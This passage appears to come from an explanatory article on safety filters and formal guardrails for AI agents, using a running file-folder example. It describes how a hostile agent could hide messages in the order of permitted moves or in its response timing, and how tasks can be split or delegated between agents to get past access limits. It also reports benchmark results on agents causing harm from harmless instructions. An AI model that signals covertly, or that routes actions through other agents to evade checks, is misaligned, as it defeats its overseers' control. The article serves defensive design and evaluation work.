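A hostile agent could also hide a message in calls that are all permitted. Twenty files can be moved in 20! different orders, which can encode about 61 bits, or roughly seven letters at eight bits each. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the agent's solution is the only correct one, so that the agent can only give that solution or decline. For Ana's folder, this would mean specifying both the final arrangement of the files and the order of the moves, which leaves the agent little to decide. A commenter adds that the agent could still signal through how long it takes to answer.

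### Guardrails for rules that need judgement

Ramnauth and colleagues describe two existing systems that check an agent's actions one by one. GuardAgent turns written safety requirements into code that monitors the agent's planned actions. VeriGuard verifies a policy in advance and then checks each action against it while the agent runs. Both need people to write precise requirements, which gets harder as the agent's tasks become more open-ended.

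The group's own system, *Grounded Observer* (2026), is meant for situations where nobody can write the requirements precisely. The group has used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. One language model proposes a reply, and a separate observer scores it against a set of rules before the user sees it. The designer gives each rule a tolerance.

In one example, a reply to a frustrated user has to score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply that scores 0.47 passes, perhaps with advice to the model to be warmer next time. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short of the minimum by 0.29, so the observer rejects it and the model must try again. If it keeps failing, the system can use a reply the designers prepared in advance.

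The observer can consider earlier turns, so it can detect when a conversation is gradually going wrong. But its scores come from programs that may misjudge a person's mood, and the designers' rules only approximate good social behaviour. The researchers state that the system provides no absolute formal guarantee. A risk budget like the tea robot's would need a separate entry for the measured rate at which the observer accepts bad replies.

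### Formal properties for teams of agents

Dividing a task among several agents creates constraints on the order of their actions. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 such constraints in temporal logic. Sixteen apply to the *host agent*, which receives the user's request and divides it into subtasks, and 14 apply to the stages that each subtask goes through.

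Their main example is a financial planner. A user asks it to create a budget and invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment. A safety property forbids the third agent from investing before the second has calculated the risk. Another property requires that every request eventually gets a response:

□ (request → ◇ response)

A filter can enforce the rule about order exactly. It records whether the risk calculation has finished and blocks the investment until it has, just as a shield blocks opening an oven until it has been switched off. But the rule doesn't require the calculation to be correct, so the agents could satisfy it with a wildly wrong estimate. A filter can't enforce the rule about responses by blocking calls, because blocking can't make an action happen.

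Allegrini and colleagues are particularly concerned about the combination of two communication standards. Agents call tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and pass tasks to one another through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. An agent without access to a sensitive tool could give a harmless-looking task to an agent that has access. Two agents could also pass the same task back and forth forever.

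Both problems affect the folder example. If Ana's agent asks a second agent to delete Ben's budget, and the second agent uses an administrator's account, the storage system will allow the deletion. The filter therefore has to apply the limits on the person who made the original request, however many agents the task has passed through.

The 30 properties describe an abstract model of how agents coordinate. To apply them to a product, engineers would still have to show that the product behaves like the model, as they must with proofs about robots.

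### Harmful actions after harmless instructions

Ana's request is harmless, and so are most requests to software agents. But developers often concentrate on teaching their models to refuse harmful ones. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models behave when the instruction itself is harmless.

The OS-Blind benchmark, published in April 2026, has 300 tasks that experts wrote by hand. The agents see screenshots of a desktop computer and control its mouse and keyboard. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the surroundings, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the task looks normal but carrying it out causes harm. For example, the user asks the agent to forward a document that contains confidential passwords.

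On those 141 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 40.4%. The open-source agents averaged over 90%. Across all 300 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 73.0%. Agents did better when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, because the models could then detect the problem and refuse.

The models mostly decided whether to refuse in the first few steps and rarely reconsidered later, when the danger became visible. Dividing the work among several agents made the results worse. When GPT-5 split the tasks into pieces that each looked harmless and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out, the system caused harm in 92.7% of all tasks.

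These figures can overstate how often a single attempt goes wrong, because the researchers ran every task three times and counted it as harmful if at least one run was. With a result of 62.4%, the share of harmful runs could be anywhere from about 21%, if each of those tasks went wrong only once, to 62.4%, if each went wrong all three times. The experts also designed every task to contain a danger, so the results don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The two Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

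For most tasks, GPT-4o judged whether the agent had caused harm, using the experts' description of what would count as harm. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts for two systems and found close agreement.

A filter would avoid one of the weaknesses that Ding and colleagues found, because its checks don't depend on the agent recognising danger. Deleting Ben's budget has the same effect on the storage system whether one agent does the whole task or five agents share it. However, an agent that uses a mouse clicks on a point on the screen instead of sending a call named "delete", and a filter that receives only the coordinates can't identify the file at risk. In that case, the operating system or the storage service would have to enforce the rule.

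Even there, a filter could help with only some of the tasks. Of the 141 tasks in which the agent itself causes the harm, 84 involve leaked data, malicious software, damage to the system or inserted code. Rules about files, programs and recipients could prevent at least some of these. The other 57 involve fraud, deceptive agreements, misinformation and harassment. In these, the harm is in what the agent writes, and an agent needs the same permissions to email Ben a threat as to email him a birthday greeting.
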